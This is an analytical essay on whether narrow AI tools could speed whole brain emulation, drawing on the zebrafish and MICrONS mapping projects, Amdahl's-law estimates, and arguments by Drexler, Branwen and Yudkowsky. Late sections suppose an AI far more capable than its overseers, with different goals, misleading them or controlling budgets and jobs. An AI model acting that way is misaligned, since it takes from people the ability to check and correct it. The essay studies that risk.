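| Smarter microscopy | Narrow tool | Build the microscope and set the quality required |
| Engineering the instruments | General assistant | Build and test prototypes |
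| Planning and maintaining mass manufacture | General assistant if people run the factories, autonomous system if they do not | Run the factories, or nothing |

The evidence on image processing supports him. He said that deep learning had begun to speed it up substantially in 2017, and the largest gains since have come from narrow programs such as PATHFINDER. Collins and colleagues say that another, RoboEM, corrects tracing errors as accurately as paid workers at a 400th of the cost. They still consider image processing a bigger bottleneck than imaging. AI can do more of this work than of any other step on the list, but the remaining work for a human brain is still enormous.

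Dalrymple was probably too optimistic about modelling. In 2023 he thought it needed only a little more structure than ordinary deep learning provides. Two years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still considered it unsolved, largely because of a lack of data on both structure and activity from the same animal. Organoids could help because a laboratory can grow many of them, record their activity and scan their structure. A narrow AI tool could then learn from the results, at least for the fast signals that organoids share with whole brains.

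Dalrymple's idea of smarter microscopy was software that aims the beam or the light where it will yield the most information, so that each image needs fewer electrons or photons. A narrow tool should be enough for this, as it is for picking trials in a robot laboratory. However, the biggest speedup in Collins and colleagues' comparison came from changing the instrument itself. Engineers made an electron beam sweep across nine neighbouring patches before the stage had to move, and the new microscopes are about ten times as fast as those used to image the earlier cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

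That was instrument engineering, Dalrymple's fourth kind of work, and people did it. General AI agents can now write much of the software that such machines need. But the obstacles in Collins's experiment were physical. A gel shrank, and a stain went to the wrong places. Slicing has similar problems. One current automatic slicer would need more than eight years to slice a mouse brain. An AI assistant can suggest a wider knife, but somebody has to test whether it cuts evenly.

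Dalrymple put mass manufacture last because it includes cost planning, repairs and replacing broken parts. He thought automating all this would take something close to a superintelligence able to maintain a fleet of robots without human help. But he was describing what an AI would need to work alone, and the plan does not require that. Sandberg suggested starting with six microscopes, then 60, then 600, and Dalrymple's costs leave room for a human workforce. People already run factories of this size. Manufacturing is also easier with fewer instruments, and 300 beamlines would need no mass production. Mass manufacture comes closest of all the steps to requiring a dangerous AI, but it is also the one that money or a better microscope could most easily remove.

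Dalrymple's ranking leaves out the chemistry of protein tags, which he considered the most likely reason for failure. This work would require molecules that bind to only one receptor, plus laboratory tests of how well they withstand washing. Protein-design programs could propose such molecules without any autonomy. The programs could also be misused, since a molecule that binds to a brain receptor could be a poison.

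The plan also lacks a computer that could run the upload. One commenter estimated that a single upload would need 300,000 times the processing power of GPT-4, or about 1.2 million graphics processors. That is 60 times Schons's figure, which was for very simple neurons running slowly. The commenter doubted that anybody could build this much computing power by 2040 without AI systems "powerful enough to render the whole strategy moot". The estimate multiplies several guesses, and a few of them could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If it is roughly right, the plan would still need new kinds of computer chip even after a perfect scan, and narrow tools for neuroscience would not provide them.

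### Sandberg's question

Sandberg thought protein tagging was a likely obstacle, but he worried more that a project would fail to connect living tissue, scans and simulations in a working loop. In a case like the simulated fish, he expected AI assistants to check the code, the scan and the recording in parallel. If they find no fault, the next step is to work out what the model is missing, which he thought takes at least human-level intelligence and deep knowledge of the field. Otherwise a team may keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fits the data well, with no idea what to investigate next.

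The host replied that it matters how often researchers reach that question. If they reach it a few times a week, automating everything else might let them reach it a few times a day. Going from three times a week to three times a day is a fivefold speedup in a five-day week. That is possible only if at least 80 per cent of the time in each round is now spent on work that AI could do almost instantly, and a round that needs a new experiment on living cells will not fit into an afternoon. The reply is more convincing if people find missing mechanisms by comparing many failures than if each mechanism takes years of thought to find, as the rat's milk reflex did.

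Researchers could get more rounds by doing some of them without any biology. Sandberg proposed a "neural pretty-printer" that would convert an artificial network whose computation is already known into realistic model neurons, fold these into a three-dimensional wiring map and produce fake scans of it. Researchers would then try to recover the original computation from the scans. Because they know the right answer, they could find faults in their software within hours and test a scanning method before building the microscope. Sandberg accepted that the fake tissue would contain only the biology its designers had thought of, so a method could pass every test and still miss something that real neurons depend on.

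## What would still take time with very strong AI

Sandberg's fake tissue would speed up only the rounds of testing that need no biology. The other rounds depend on living cells, gels and microscopes, which good software cannot speed up much. In a 2026 memo, a biosecurity researcher at Open Philanthropy with a doctorate in physics, who writes online as djbinder, estimated how long a human emulation would still take if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) already existed.

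djbinder wrote the memo with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, claiming the ideas and extensive editing as human work but crediting Claude with most of the appendices. The detailed costings are in those appendices, and some of them contain mistakes.

### Three steps in sequence

A superintelligence would make tracing neurons and proofreading the traces almost free, and it would design the experiments. Three physical jobs would remain. A team would first have to learn how synapses change over hours and days, then scan and emulate a whole mouse brain to see whether the emulation behaves like the mouse, and only then scan a person. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later discovered it had missed an important protein could not scan the same brain again.

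| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Growing neurons and measuring how their synapses change | 3–12 months | Neurons take one to three months to mature, and the project needs two to four batches |
| Full test on a mouse | 2–4 months | Each attempt takes weeks to months |
| Human scan | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation and the number of microscopes |

These steps add up to between seven and 20 months. djbinder's best case is about six months, which assumes that simulations replace most experiments, everything works the first time, the project spends around $10 billion on equipment and the steps overlap slightly. A more realistic guess is more than twelve months, and a cautious team might add a test on monkeys. The memo's summary puts emulation several years after AGI, which fits this schedule only if a good deal goes wrong.

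### Learning how synapses change

To take one measurement, a robot or technician grows a neuron of a known type in a dish, stimulates it under chosen chemical conditions and waits. They then fix the cell chemically and use a microscope to record the state of its molecules. Fixing kills the cell, so each neuron can be measured at only one moment.

djbinder estimates that a million such measurements would take 60 microscopes, five automated cell-culture systems and about $100 million over a year. A hundred million would take 6,000 microscopes and $5–10 billion. Nobody knows which number is closer to what an emulation needs. Researchers worked out the classic timing rules for one type of synapse from around a hundred recordings, and fitted models of single chemical pathways to between 1,000 and 10,000 measurements. The human brain has perhaps 100 to 1,000 types of neuron. If each type follows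 its own rule, a million measurements would allow at least 1,000 per type. If the rules depend heavily on context, the project might need a hundred million or more.

Those prices are for a year-long campaign, which is too slow for the best-case schedule. Doing a hundred million measurements in three months would take four times as many microscopes, or 24,000, so the low prices don't apply to the short schedule.

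The alternative is to simulate the chemistry. One published simulation tracked about 1,000 molecules inside a dendritic spine, the small bump on a neuron where a synapse sits. Simulating ten seconds of biological time took about 2,400 processor-core-hours. Covering minutes or hours, with more of the chemistry, would cost between $20,000 and $2 million per simulated measurement, compared with $30–100 for a real one. But a simulation shows every molecule at every moment, so a project might need 10 to 100 times fewer simulated measurements than real ones.

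Extra intelligence would help more with simulation than with cell culture. A superintelligence could choose better cell experiments, but the cells would still take months to mature. It could choose better simulations too, and write faster programs to run them. In the schedule, good simulations remove the need for one or two batches of neurons, which saves roughly three to six months.

### Scanning a human brain in a year

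By the memo's estimate, scanning a human brain would take about 16,000 light-sheet microscopes running for a year on expanded tissue, 375 times less microscope time than Dalrymple's estimate implies. The memo's figure is based on two existing methods. One resolves single synapses but images only 1.3 cubic millimetres a year per microscope, so a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years. The other collects data 56 times faster, but its resolution is too coarse to trace neurons. The memo's estimate depends on engineers combining the first method's resolution with the second's full speed.

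Manufacturers make a few hundred such research microscopes a year. djbinder expects parts for 16,000 to cost $0.8–1.6 billion if bought at scale, and thinks a single large factory could supply the labour. The schedule requires finishing in two to four months, which would take 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes. Each round of staining shows four to six proteins, so measuring 20 would also roughly quadruple the imaging.

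Workers would cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre, and 1,000 to 2,000 people would spend a year handling them. A one-millimetre block that swells 16-fold would be 1.6 centimetres across, not 16 centimetres as stated in Claude's appendix, so all the gels in process at one time would fill about 27 litres rather than 27 cubic metres. The appendix's estimate of ten to twenty rooms of racks is based on the larger size. The appendix also allows four to five days per block, although the steps it lists for one round of staining add up to less than two. Correcting these mistakes makes the laboratory smaller and the preparation quicker, but the project would need just as many microscopes.

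The memo also states that 20 electron microscopes scanned a mouse brain in about four years, but nobody has done this. The figure is close to the Wellcome Trust's five-year estimate, which was only a projection.

djbinder doubts that a superintelligence could find a much faster way to scan, because the brain's 170 trillion synapses hold about two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of information spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres, and no known signal could carry that much out of a living brain without damaging it. This is a good argument against scanning living people, but a weaker one against faster scans of dead tissue, because a ten-nanometre scan collects about 500,000 times as much data as has to be extracted. A microscope that skipped most of the uninformative tissue could be much faster without breaking any physical law, and Dalrymple's idea of aiming the beam at the parts that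 matter is a step in that direction.

### Must the modelling wait for near-AGI?

djbinder also estimates how much money spent now would shorten the schedule later. The answer is very little. All the work on emulation before AGI would save between half a month and three months, and a $100 million investment about nine days. The reason given is that working out how neurons behave and change "requires near-AGI capabilities and cannot meaningfully be pre-done". This is the objection to the emulation plan at its sharpest.

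The memo supports this claim mainly with evidence that the problem is hard. Small disturbances to the chemistry behind slow synaptic change have large effects. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and a change of one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how they think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for synaptic change might therefore resemble the original person on long-term drugs. The memo adds that almost nobody is working on these rules, and that it is unclear how far people could get without AI close to AGI. But if almost nobody has tried, the lack of progress is weak evidence of what a well-funded team with narrow tools could do.

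The memo's own cost estimates also count against the claim. The slow parts of the modelling step are growing cells and reading out their molecules, and people could buy the equipment for a million measurements today. Fitting a rule that predicts a neuron's later state from its earlier state and inputs is an ordinary prediction task for a narrow tool. Even if the rules turned out to be incomplete, the measurements would still be available to a stronger AI later.

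The claim is stronger for choosing the measurements. A million readings of the wrong molecules would be nearly useless, and so would readings taken at the wrong times, as Byrnes's example of taste aversion suggests. Choosing well might take something like a very good scientist. But "near-AGI" is a loose term for that, since it could mean an assistant that suggests which molecules to stain or a system that runs the whole program by itself for months. Only the second clearly has the autonomy that worries Salamon.

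A fairly cheap experiment could test the claim. A team would collect about ten thousand measurements from one type of neuron in dishes, train a predictor on them, and see whether it also predicts how synapses change in living tissue during natural activity. Nobody has tried to learn the full rules of synaptic change for even one type of neuron, and djbinder regards it as unknown whether rules fitted to laboratory stimulation hold outside the laboratory. Success would be good evidence against the claim, and an emulated fly or fish that could learn as the real animal does, built without near-AGI, would be stronger evidence against it. Repeated failures that neither people nor their tools could explain would support the claim.

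### Why Amodei expects a longer wait

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and once worked in neuroscience, is less optimistic about when uploading will arrive, although the AI he imagines in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is about as capable. He supposes that millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields can work at 10 to 100 times human speed and direct laboratory equipment. He expects such AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology, including neuroscience, into five to ten years. But he thinks uploading, though almost certainly possible in principle, will probably take longer because of "significant technological and societal challenges".

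Amodei does not list the challenges, but we can infer something about their size from his other figures. If uploading still isn't ready after 50 to 100 years' worth of progress, either it is further away than that at the human pace, or AI speeds it up less than it speeds up the rest of neuroscience. A tenfold speedup would cut Schons's earliest baseline of 22 years to just over two, and the median neuroscientist's 99 years to about ten. Amodei's view therefore fits the pessimistic baselines much better than the optimistic ones.

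Amodei's reasons for expecting a tenfold speedup and not a hundredfold one also apply to emulation. Cells and animals develop at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Equipment takes several attempts to get right, and some lessons cannot be deduced in advance. Running many projects in parallel helps but does not remove the delay within each one. The memo's estimate of about a year leaves most of this out, since it allows only one or two attempts at the mouse. The difference between one year and more than five to ten years may come largely from how many attempts fail, plus the social obstacles he counts.

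Amodei also gives the best reason to think that extra intelligence could ease the physical limits. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter cells, drives more than half of progress in biology. Many of these discoveries could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He includes expansion microscopy, the method the memo's 16,000 microscopes depend on, among such discoveries in neuroscience. If a superintelligence invented a method to replace it, the present schedule would no longer apply.

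Amodei expects a tenfold speedup from a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs the people or robots who carry them out, and invents new methods, rather than from AI that only analyses data. Apart from the physical handling, the virtual biologist does all four jobs in research autonomy. Amodei does cite AlphaFold, a narrow tool that predicts the shapes of proteins, as evidence of what AI can do in biology, but his tenfold figure is not evidence that narrow tools could achieve the same speed.

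### How much extra intelligence buys

Schons expects AI to speed up some parts of the work enormously, but he doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Chemistry and physics limit how fast the main bottlenecks can go, and much of the skill comes from years of hands-on training. A good model may also turn out to need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few, which would add to the physical work.

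His doubt can be put as a formula. Suppose that physical steps take up a share *p* of a project's time and that AI cannot shorten them. If AI makes everything else *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*)

The table compares an AI that makes the other work five times faster with one that makes it a hundred times faster.

| Share of time that is physical | Speedup if other work is 5 times faster | Speedup if other work is 100 times faster |
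|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| 30 per cent | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 50 per cent | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 70 per cent | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Under Sandberg's median baseline of 38 years, if physical steps take half the time, the weaker AI saves 15 years and the stronger one saves 19. Making the AI's share of the work another twenty times faster saves less than four more years. Extra intelligence would save much more time if physical steps were a small part of the total. The memo implies that they are, since it describes a superintelligence finishing in a year or two what would otherwise take decades. Nobody has measured how much of an emulation project is physical.

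The table also overstates how much time weak AI would save, because it assumes that weak AI can help with all the work that isn't physical. Suppose that half the time goes on physical work and another fifth on working out which mechanism is missing, a task that narrow tools cannot speed up at all. Making the remaining 30 per cent five times faster then saves only nine years out of 38, while the stronger AI, which can also look for the missing mechanism, still saves 19. Most of the gap between weak and strong AI would come from the search for that mechanism.

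Better judgement could also shorten the physical part by reducing the number of attempts. If people with narrow tools needed 30 full tests on mice, one after another, at three months each, the tests would take seven and a half years. A superintelligence that needed only three of these tests would finish in nine months. People could close some of that gap by paying to run several tests at once, but only where one test doesn't depend on the result of another.

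## Many tools in one program: the zebrafish and cubic-millimetre mouse projects

Nobody has run a full emulation project, so any figure for how much of it is physical work or judgement is a guess. Two projects give some idea. One studied a whole young zebrafish and the other a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and each recorded neurons in the living animal before mapping the wiring of the same tissue. Both used narrow tools at almost every step, and both have taken most of a decade.

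### One fish through every step

The zebrafish project brings together Harvard, Google Research and the Janelia Research Campus, which the Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds. According to Schons, it began in 2019, has cost more than $10 million, and took hundreds of attempts to both record a fish and scan its brain. If any step fails, even a late one, the team has to start again with another fish.

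During the recording, the fish's head was fixed but its tail could move. Lueckmann and colleagues projected a moving pattern beneath the fish and measured electrical signals from its tail to estimate how hard it was trying to swim. Software then adjusted the pattern's speed, so to the fish it looked as if it was moving through water. In one of the nine tasks, the researchers changed how far each effort appeared to carry the fish, and it learned to swim harder or more gently.

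Existing software could not process the result. The brain had changed shape over the two hours, so a neuron's position at the end no longer matched its position at the start, and simple shifting and stretching did not correct this. The group wrote a program that estimated how every part of the image had moved at each time step. Existing methods for finding cell bodies also failed, so people outlined about 2,000 neurons by hand and trained a flood-filling network on them. Other programs later traced the neurons in the electron microscope images, detected synapses and matched the two sets of images. People decided what each program should do, such as find where one cell ends and the next begins.

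A steering committee of six makes the decisions, according to Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, with three members from Janelia, two from Harvard and one from Google. Proofreading has been the slowest of the final steps. The recording and the scan were complete by March 2025, but people are still correcting the map. Janelia estimates that proofreading roughly 140,000 neurons would take one person about 35 years in total. That is about half an hour per neuron, at the upper end of what Schons estimates for a fly.

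The draft map, finished in 2026, covers the whole brain but still contains errors that people intend to fix. Google Research's *Open datasets* calls it the first complete connectome of a vertebrate, while Janelia, Google's partner, says the work is not yet complete and releases numbered snapshots. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain described the public dataset as preliminary and said the fully proofread map was still to come. Other laboratories can apply to use the map if they agree not to submit papers before 1 December 2027.

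Modelling has hardly started. Janelia lists wiring-based models of brain-wide activity as a goal, and 28 research groups have joined the collaboration. The first results concern particular circuits. *Recurrent Networks Across Inter- and Intra- Regions in the Whole Brain*, a 2026 conference abstract from Harvard, describes a fish recorded and mapped in the same way, probably the same animal. The researchers found loops of neurons within the circuits that command movement, and used the recordings to work out how the loops might coordinate movement.

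Two gaps in the data will limit modellers. The recording covers 71,721 cells, about half as many as the map contains, so the activity of many mapped neurons is unknown. The map also shows little about which molecules each neuron contains. A separate Harvard-led atlas has molecular labels for 40,000 neurons, but it comes from a different fish. Modellers who want activity, wiring and molecules together will have to combine data from at least two animals or collect all three kinds of data from a new fish.

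### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

The mouse project, MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), was an American government program of about $100 million that began in 2016, according to The New York Times (2025). IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded it. GeekWire reported that IARPA gave $21 million to Baylor College of Medicine in Texas, whose researchers would record the neurons, and $18.7 million to the Allen Institute in Seattle, which would slice and image the tissue. A team at Princeton University would trace the neurons.

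IARPA wanted to learn how the cortex computes in order to improve machine learning, according to the project's website, MICrONS Explorer's *A virtual observatory of the cortex*. Better AI was therefore this funder's purpose, whereas Salamon worries that brain research will speed up brain-like AI as a side effect.

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) describes how the work passed between the three sites. At Baylor, researchers showed film clips and moving patterns to an awake mouse on a treadmill, in 14 sessions of about 84 minutes, and recorded roughly 75,900 neurons. They then shipped the mouse to Seattle, where technicians cut the tissue into 27,972 slices. The cutting machine was automatic, but people watched it in shifts, day and night, for 12 days, ready to stop it at once because losing several slices in a row could have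 ruined the map.

Even so, they had to change the knife partway through, which left the tissue in two parts. Software traced the parts separately, and people have proofread only the larger one. Imaging took five microscopes about six months.

Recording, cutting and imaging took about seven months of the nearly nine years between the contracts and the main publication in April 2025. Much of the remaining time must have gone into building the methods, tracing, proofreading and analysis. *Nature* received the paper in April 2023 and accepted it 22 months later, and no tracing program would have shortened that review. A second project could reuse the methods and would probably be much faster.

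The table below shows how few neurons made it through every step.

| Stage | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Recorded in the living mouse | about 75,900 |
| Traced as separate cells in the larger part | 84,035 |
| Matched between recording and map by two programs that agree | 29,620 |
| Matched between recording and map by experts | 15,439 |
| Output fibre (axon) proofread, by September 2024 | 1,433 |
| Proofread in full for the study comparing activity with wiring | 85 |

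The programs are good at some of these steps. Where the two matching programs agreed, they gave the same answer as the experts 89 per cent of the time. Another program found places where neurons had been wrongly fused and made more than 164,000 corrections by itself. The project's million or so corrections include these, so dividing that total by 1,433 would overstate the human work per neuron. Accounts of the project give a total of over 200,000 cells, but this covers every cell in the volume, including many that are not neurons. Very few of the cells have a proofread axon.

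Without proofreading, an axon is useless for studying connections, according to MICrONS Explorer's *Proofreading and Data Quality*. An axon needs 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader extending axons can make 400 to 600 a week. A typical axon therefore takes about a week, which agrees with Schons's 40 hours per mouse neuron. The other 82,000 or so axons would take one person about 1,600 years. The consortium first traced this tissue years before PATHFINDER existed. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain held here, the work would take about 19 years.

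Proofreading continues, but slowly. Three releases between September 2024 and April 2025 each extended the axons of 250 to 350 cells, according to MICrONS Explorer's *Data Release notes for the Cubic Millimeter (MM^3) Dataset*. At about a thousand cells a year, the rest would take around 80 years. People also choose which cells to correct based on what they want to study, and outside scientists can submit requests through a program funded by the National Institutes of Health. The tracing software has no information about these research goals.

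The modelling in MICrONS was also narrow. Researchers trained a neural network on the mouse's responses to films until it could predict how each recorded neuron would respond to new ones. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* used the network to describe what each neuron responds to, compared this with the wiring, and found that neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect to each other, across layers and visual areas. Because the network learned from the recordings, it is, in Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, a simulation of the tissue and not an emulation. After nine years the project had a map and a predictive model of one cubic millimetre, but no working model built from the map.

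### How much one fast tool speeds up the whole

The formula for physical delays is a form of Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out in the 1960s to show how much a faster part speeds up a whole machine. It applies to any project whose steps follow one another. If *p* now stands for the share of the work that runs *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

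If tools like PATHFINDER could do 60 per cent of an emulation project 80 times faster, the project would take 0.4 + 0.6/80, or 0.4075, of its original time, making it about 2.5 times faster. A 22-year project would take nine years, saving 13, and a 42-year project would take 17, saving 25. The 60 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the share.

Making these tools even faster would help very little, so it is better to find a tool for another step. The next table shows a hypothetical project with five equally long steps (recording, scanning, tracing, modelling, and deciding what to do next), which become 80 times faster one at a time. Nobody expects to record or scan 80 times faster soon, so the lower rows are more speculative than the upper ones.

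| Steps with a fast tool | Speed of the whole project | Saved from 22 years | Saved from 42 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 1.7 times | 9 years | 17 years |
| 3 | 2.5 times | 13 years | 25 years |
| 4 | 4.8 times | 17 years | 33 years |
| 5 | 80 times | 22 years | 41 years |

Each tool saves the same number of years, but the last one increases speed by far the most. Someone who only wants emulation decades sooner can do without a fast tool for one of the steps and lose just a few years. But without that tool they could not keep pace with a rival who has automated all five steps, because the rival works 17 times faster.

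Real projects don't fit the formula exactly. Steps overlap. For example, Lueckmann and colleagues published their forecasting test while others were still proofreading the map of the same fish's brain, so faster proofreading would have brought forward only the work that needed the map. Laboratories also tend to use faster tools to map bigger brains. Schons describes a National Institutes of Health program that aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to be ready for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033.

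### More activity, fewer finished products

AI tools now write a lot of code, so software development is an example of what happens when one step becomes much faster. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan describes the study in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

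If we treat these figures as speeds, coding became 2.8 times faster and releases 1.3 times faster. Amdahl's law would give that result if writing code were about 36 per cent of the work behind a release. This estimate is rough, because 180 per cent is the top of the range and some of the extra code may never have been meant for release. Still, the law predicts such a gap when testing, review and decisions about what to build remain slow.

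A fast tool can also create extra work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding assistant, with similar projects that did not. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the gain soon faded. Their code stayed more complicated and kept triggering more warnings from automatic checkers, which helped slow later work.

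Amdahl's formula leaves out this extra work. Suppose the tools in the 60 per cent example also created checking and repair work that took a tenth as long as the original project. The speedup would fall from 2.5 to 2.0, and the 22-year project would save 11 years instead of 13. In brain mapping, false joins would be a likely source of such work. If software fuses two neurons and nobody notices, modellers may spend months adjusting parameters to explain a connection that does not exist.

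Brain mapping might do better than software, because proofreading is a known backlog and a more accurate map is more useful. But we can't assume that an 84-fold gain in tracing will produce anything close to an 84-fold gain in working models.

### Drexler and Branwen on who puts the pieces together

In both projects, people carried results from one tool to the next and decided what to do with them. The objection to the emulation plan assumes that a fast project would need an AI to take over this work, and that such an AI would be a powerful general agent. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, disputed this kind of assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019).

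Drexler describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Each service does a bounded task with limited time and resources, then delivers a result. Enough services, including some that help develop new ones, can together do nearly anything a general agent could. Planning can be divided in the same way. Some systems propose plans, others look for flaws or estimate costs, and people choose among them. Nothing in this arrangement needs a lasting goal of its own, however capable the parts become.

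MICrONS is a small example of this. Three sites exchanged a mouse, images and traced cells, and the project worked because people knew its purpose, which no program needed to represent. IARPA set the goal and had a manager to coordinate the sites, while Clay Reid of the Allen Institute assembled the team that led the work, according to the institute's *Learning the language of the brain*. More than 150 researchers took part. Drexler's view doesn't require replacing them. Zanichelli and colleagues also treat coordination as a problem for organisations, and recommend focused research organisations and start-ups with reliable long-term funding.

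Gwern Branwen argues in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the arrangement will not last. His economic argument is that organisations that let AI act will tend to beat those that make it wait for a person to approve each step, because waiting is slower. He also argues that choosing actions makes a system better at its task. An AI that can decide which data to collect, which calculation to run and when to stop will learn more from the same resources than one that receives a fixed set of data.

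Branwen's second reason applies to proofreading. A program that could identify which connections mattered most to a model could choose which axons to correct next, and would probably produce a more useful map per hour of human work. It would be an agent by Branwen's standard, since it would take a series of actions towards a goal, but those actions would only reorder a list of axons. A system can therefore gain a good deal from choosing its own data without being able to do anything dangerous.

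The economic reason is weaker among brain-mapping laboratories than among companies. The zebrafish partners pooled their work, and their rule against early papers gives every group more than a year with the data before anyone can publish. Janelia also avoids work that others would do anyway, and McMurray (2026) reports in *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* that its leaders judged programs partly on this basis. A company selling emulations or a project racing to finish before AGI would face more pressure. People with that strategic motive are thus most tempted to give up human control, since their rivals are AI developers who may already have handed choices to AI.

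Janelia already plans to give AI a larger role. In June 2026 it announced a tool to help generate hypotheses, design experiments and interpret data. Those are three of the four jobs in research autonomy, although the tool is meant to assist people with them. Nelson Spruston, Janelia's executive director, told McMurray the aim is to see whether AI can "sharpen the thinking of human scientists". He also said such a system will be necessary to handle the amount of data from whole-brain imaging. If he is right, the amount of data can create pressure to give AI more of the work even without competition.

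### Whether replacing the human integrator brings in the danger

The decisions people made in the two projects differ a great deal in how much power they carry.

| Decision | Who made it | What an AI would need in order to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the cutting machine when slices are at risk | Technicians | A fast detector and control of one machine |
| Match a recorded cell to a traced one | Experts, then programs | Images of both, and no power to act |
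| Choose which axons to correct next | Scientists, partly at others' request | Knowledge of the planned studies and control of a work queue |
| Decide which animal to study next | Heads of the institution | Knowledge of the whole field and control of budgets and jobs |

An AI could take over the first three without becoming dangerous in Salamon's sense. If its goals were wrong, it could spoil a brain sample or waste proofreaders' time, which would be expensive but not catastrophic.

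The last decision is different. Janelia is closing six to eight rodent laboratories over about three years and turning to *Danionella*, a small fish that stays transparent as an adult, so researchers can image its whole brain while it behaves. Janelia's leaders had to judge which unknowns matter, what instruments will soon be able to do, and what other laboratories are likely to neglect. An AI that made such decisions well would need very broad knowledge. If it could also carry them out, it would control money, equipment and people's jobs for years, and its goals would matter a great deal.

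The danger therefore depends on both an AI's competence at judging what a project should do next and its authority to act on that judgement. The word "integrator" covers both, but in Drexler's arrangement an AI can have the competence while people keep the authority. That protects people as long as they can understand the AI's advice and have time to refuse it. It protects them less if the AI is much more capable than they are and has different goals, since it could mislead them. Such a system might not count as passively safe even if it never operated an instrument.

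How much time people have depends on how well the other tools work. In the five-step example, deciding what to do next takes 20 per cent of the time at the start. Once the other four steps are 80 times faster, it takes 95 per cent of the remaining time, even though people decide as quickly as before. The success of narrow tools would then create the strongest argument for replacing the people who direct them.

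How hard that argument would be to resist depends on the baseline. With a 42-year baseline, people could keep making every decision at their present pace and still finish 33 years early. With a 22-year baseline, they would finish 17 years early, and to save 20 they would have to make decisions about two and a half times as fast. Good advice might be enough for that, particularly if it spared them some failed experiments. But these figures assume an 80-fold speedup in recording and scanning, which no present tool comes close to. If those steps stay slow, even handing every decision to an AI will not save 20 of the 22 years.

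## The argument that no weak AI can do anything decisive, applied to emulation

Slow microscopes and slow decisions would limit the emulation plan even if AI posed no danger. Some critics object more generally that any AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to change what happens when AGI arrives, whatever its owners use it for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022).

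### Yudkowsky's premises

Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because powerful processors are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If the most careful developer builds only a harmless system, the others will carry on. He therefore thinks somebody has to perform a pivotal act, an action strong enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors that AI runs on. He does not recommend this, but offers it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the act must be.

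Five of his points bear on emulation:

1. Somebody must perform a pivotal act. A safe system that leaves rivals free to build a dangerous one does not prevent the catastrophe.
2. An AI that can perform a pivotal act is not passively safe. Keeping AGI from appearing anywhere takes a great deal of power, and a system with that much power could cause a catastrophe if its goals were wrong.
3. If weak means were enough, people could act now. They can't, because their opponents are about as capable as they are, so they would need an AI that can do things they could not work out themselves.
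4. Skills spread to unwanted tasks. The methods that training finds most easily for the tasks we want also work on tasks we don't want, just as nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones.
5. Practice on safe tasks is not enough. An AI can't learn by failing at a pivotal act a million times, so it would have to carry its skills from cheap, safe tasks to an unfamiliar and dangerous one.

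If all five hold, there is no weak pivotal act, meaning one that a passively safe AI could carry out. Part of Yudkowsky's evidence is that people have looked for such an act and found none. One good example would refute him, and the emulation plan looks like a candidate because it uses AI only to help with neuroscience.

### Uploading as a pivotal act

Some people have discussed uploading as a pivotal act. In one version, a project uploads a few people it trusts, who spend a thousand subjective years working out how to make AI safe. A commenter on Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) proposed another, in which thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers would monitor AGI projects around the world and step in before one became dangerous. The commenter preferred this to melting processors because it destroys less and seems easier to align. But in this proposal an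 AGI builds the emulations, so it would count against Yudkowsky's argument only if narrow tools and human scientists could build them instead.

Both versions also need emulations that run much faster than djbinder expects. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation would need computing power equivalent to 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 processors, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at no more than about five times human speed. At that speed, a thousand years of thought would take 200 years, and Salamon's four-year lead would give each emulated researcher 20 years of work instead of the 4,000 she imagined. A thousand copies would use 10 to 40 million processors and cost $175–700 billion a year. Better chips could change these figures a lot, but if they are roughly right, the first emulations would do only as much research as a small institute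 and would be very expensive to run.

Speeding up neuroscience is not a pivotal act by itself. The tools would help people finish an emulation, and the emulated people would then have to do years of useful work. Finally, they or a government acting on their results would have to stop dangerous AGI projects or show everyone how to build AGI safely. Yudkowsky's second premise concerns only that last step. The weak tools' role would have ended long before then, and the emulated people who took over would not be passively safe.

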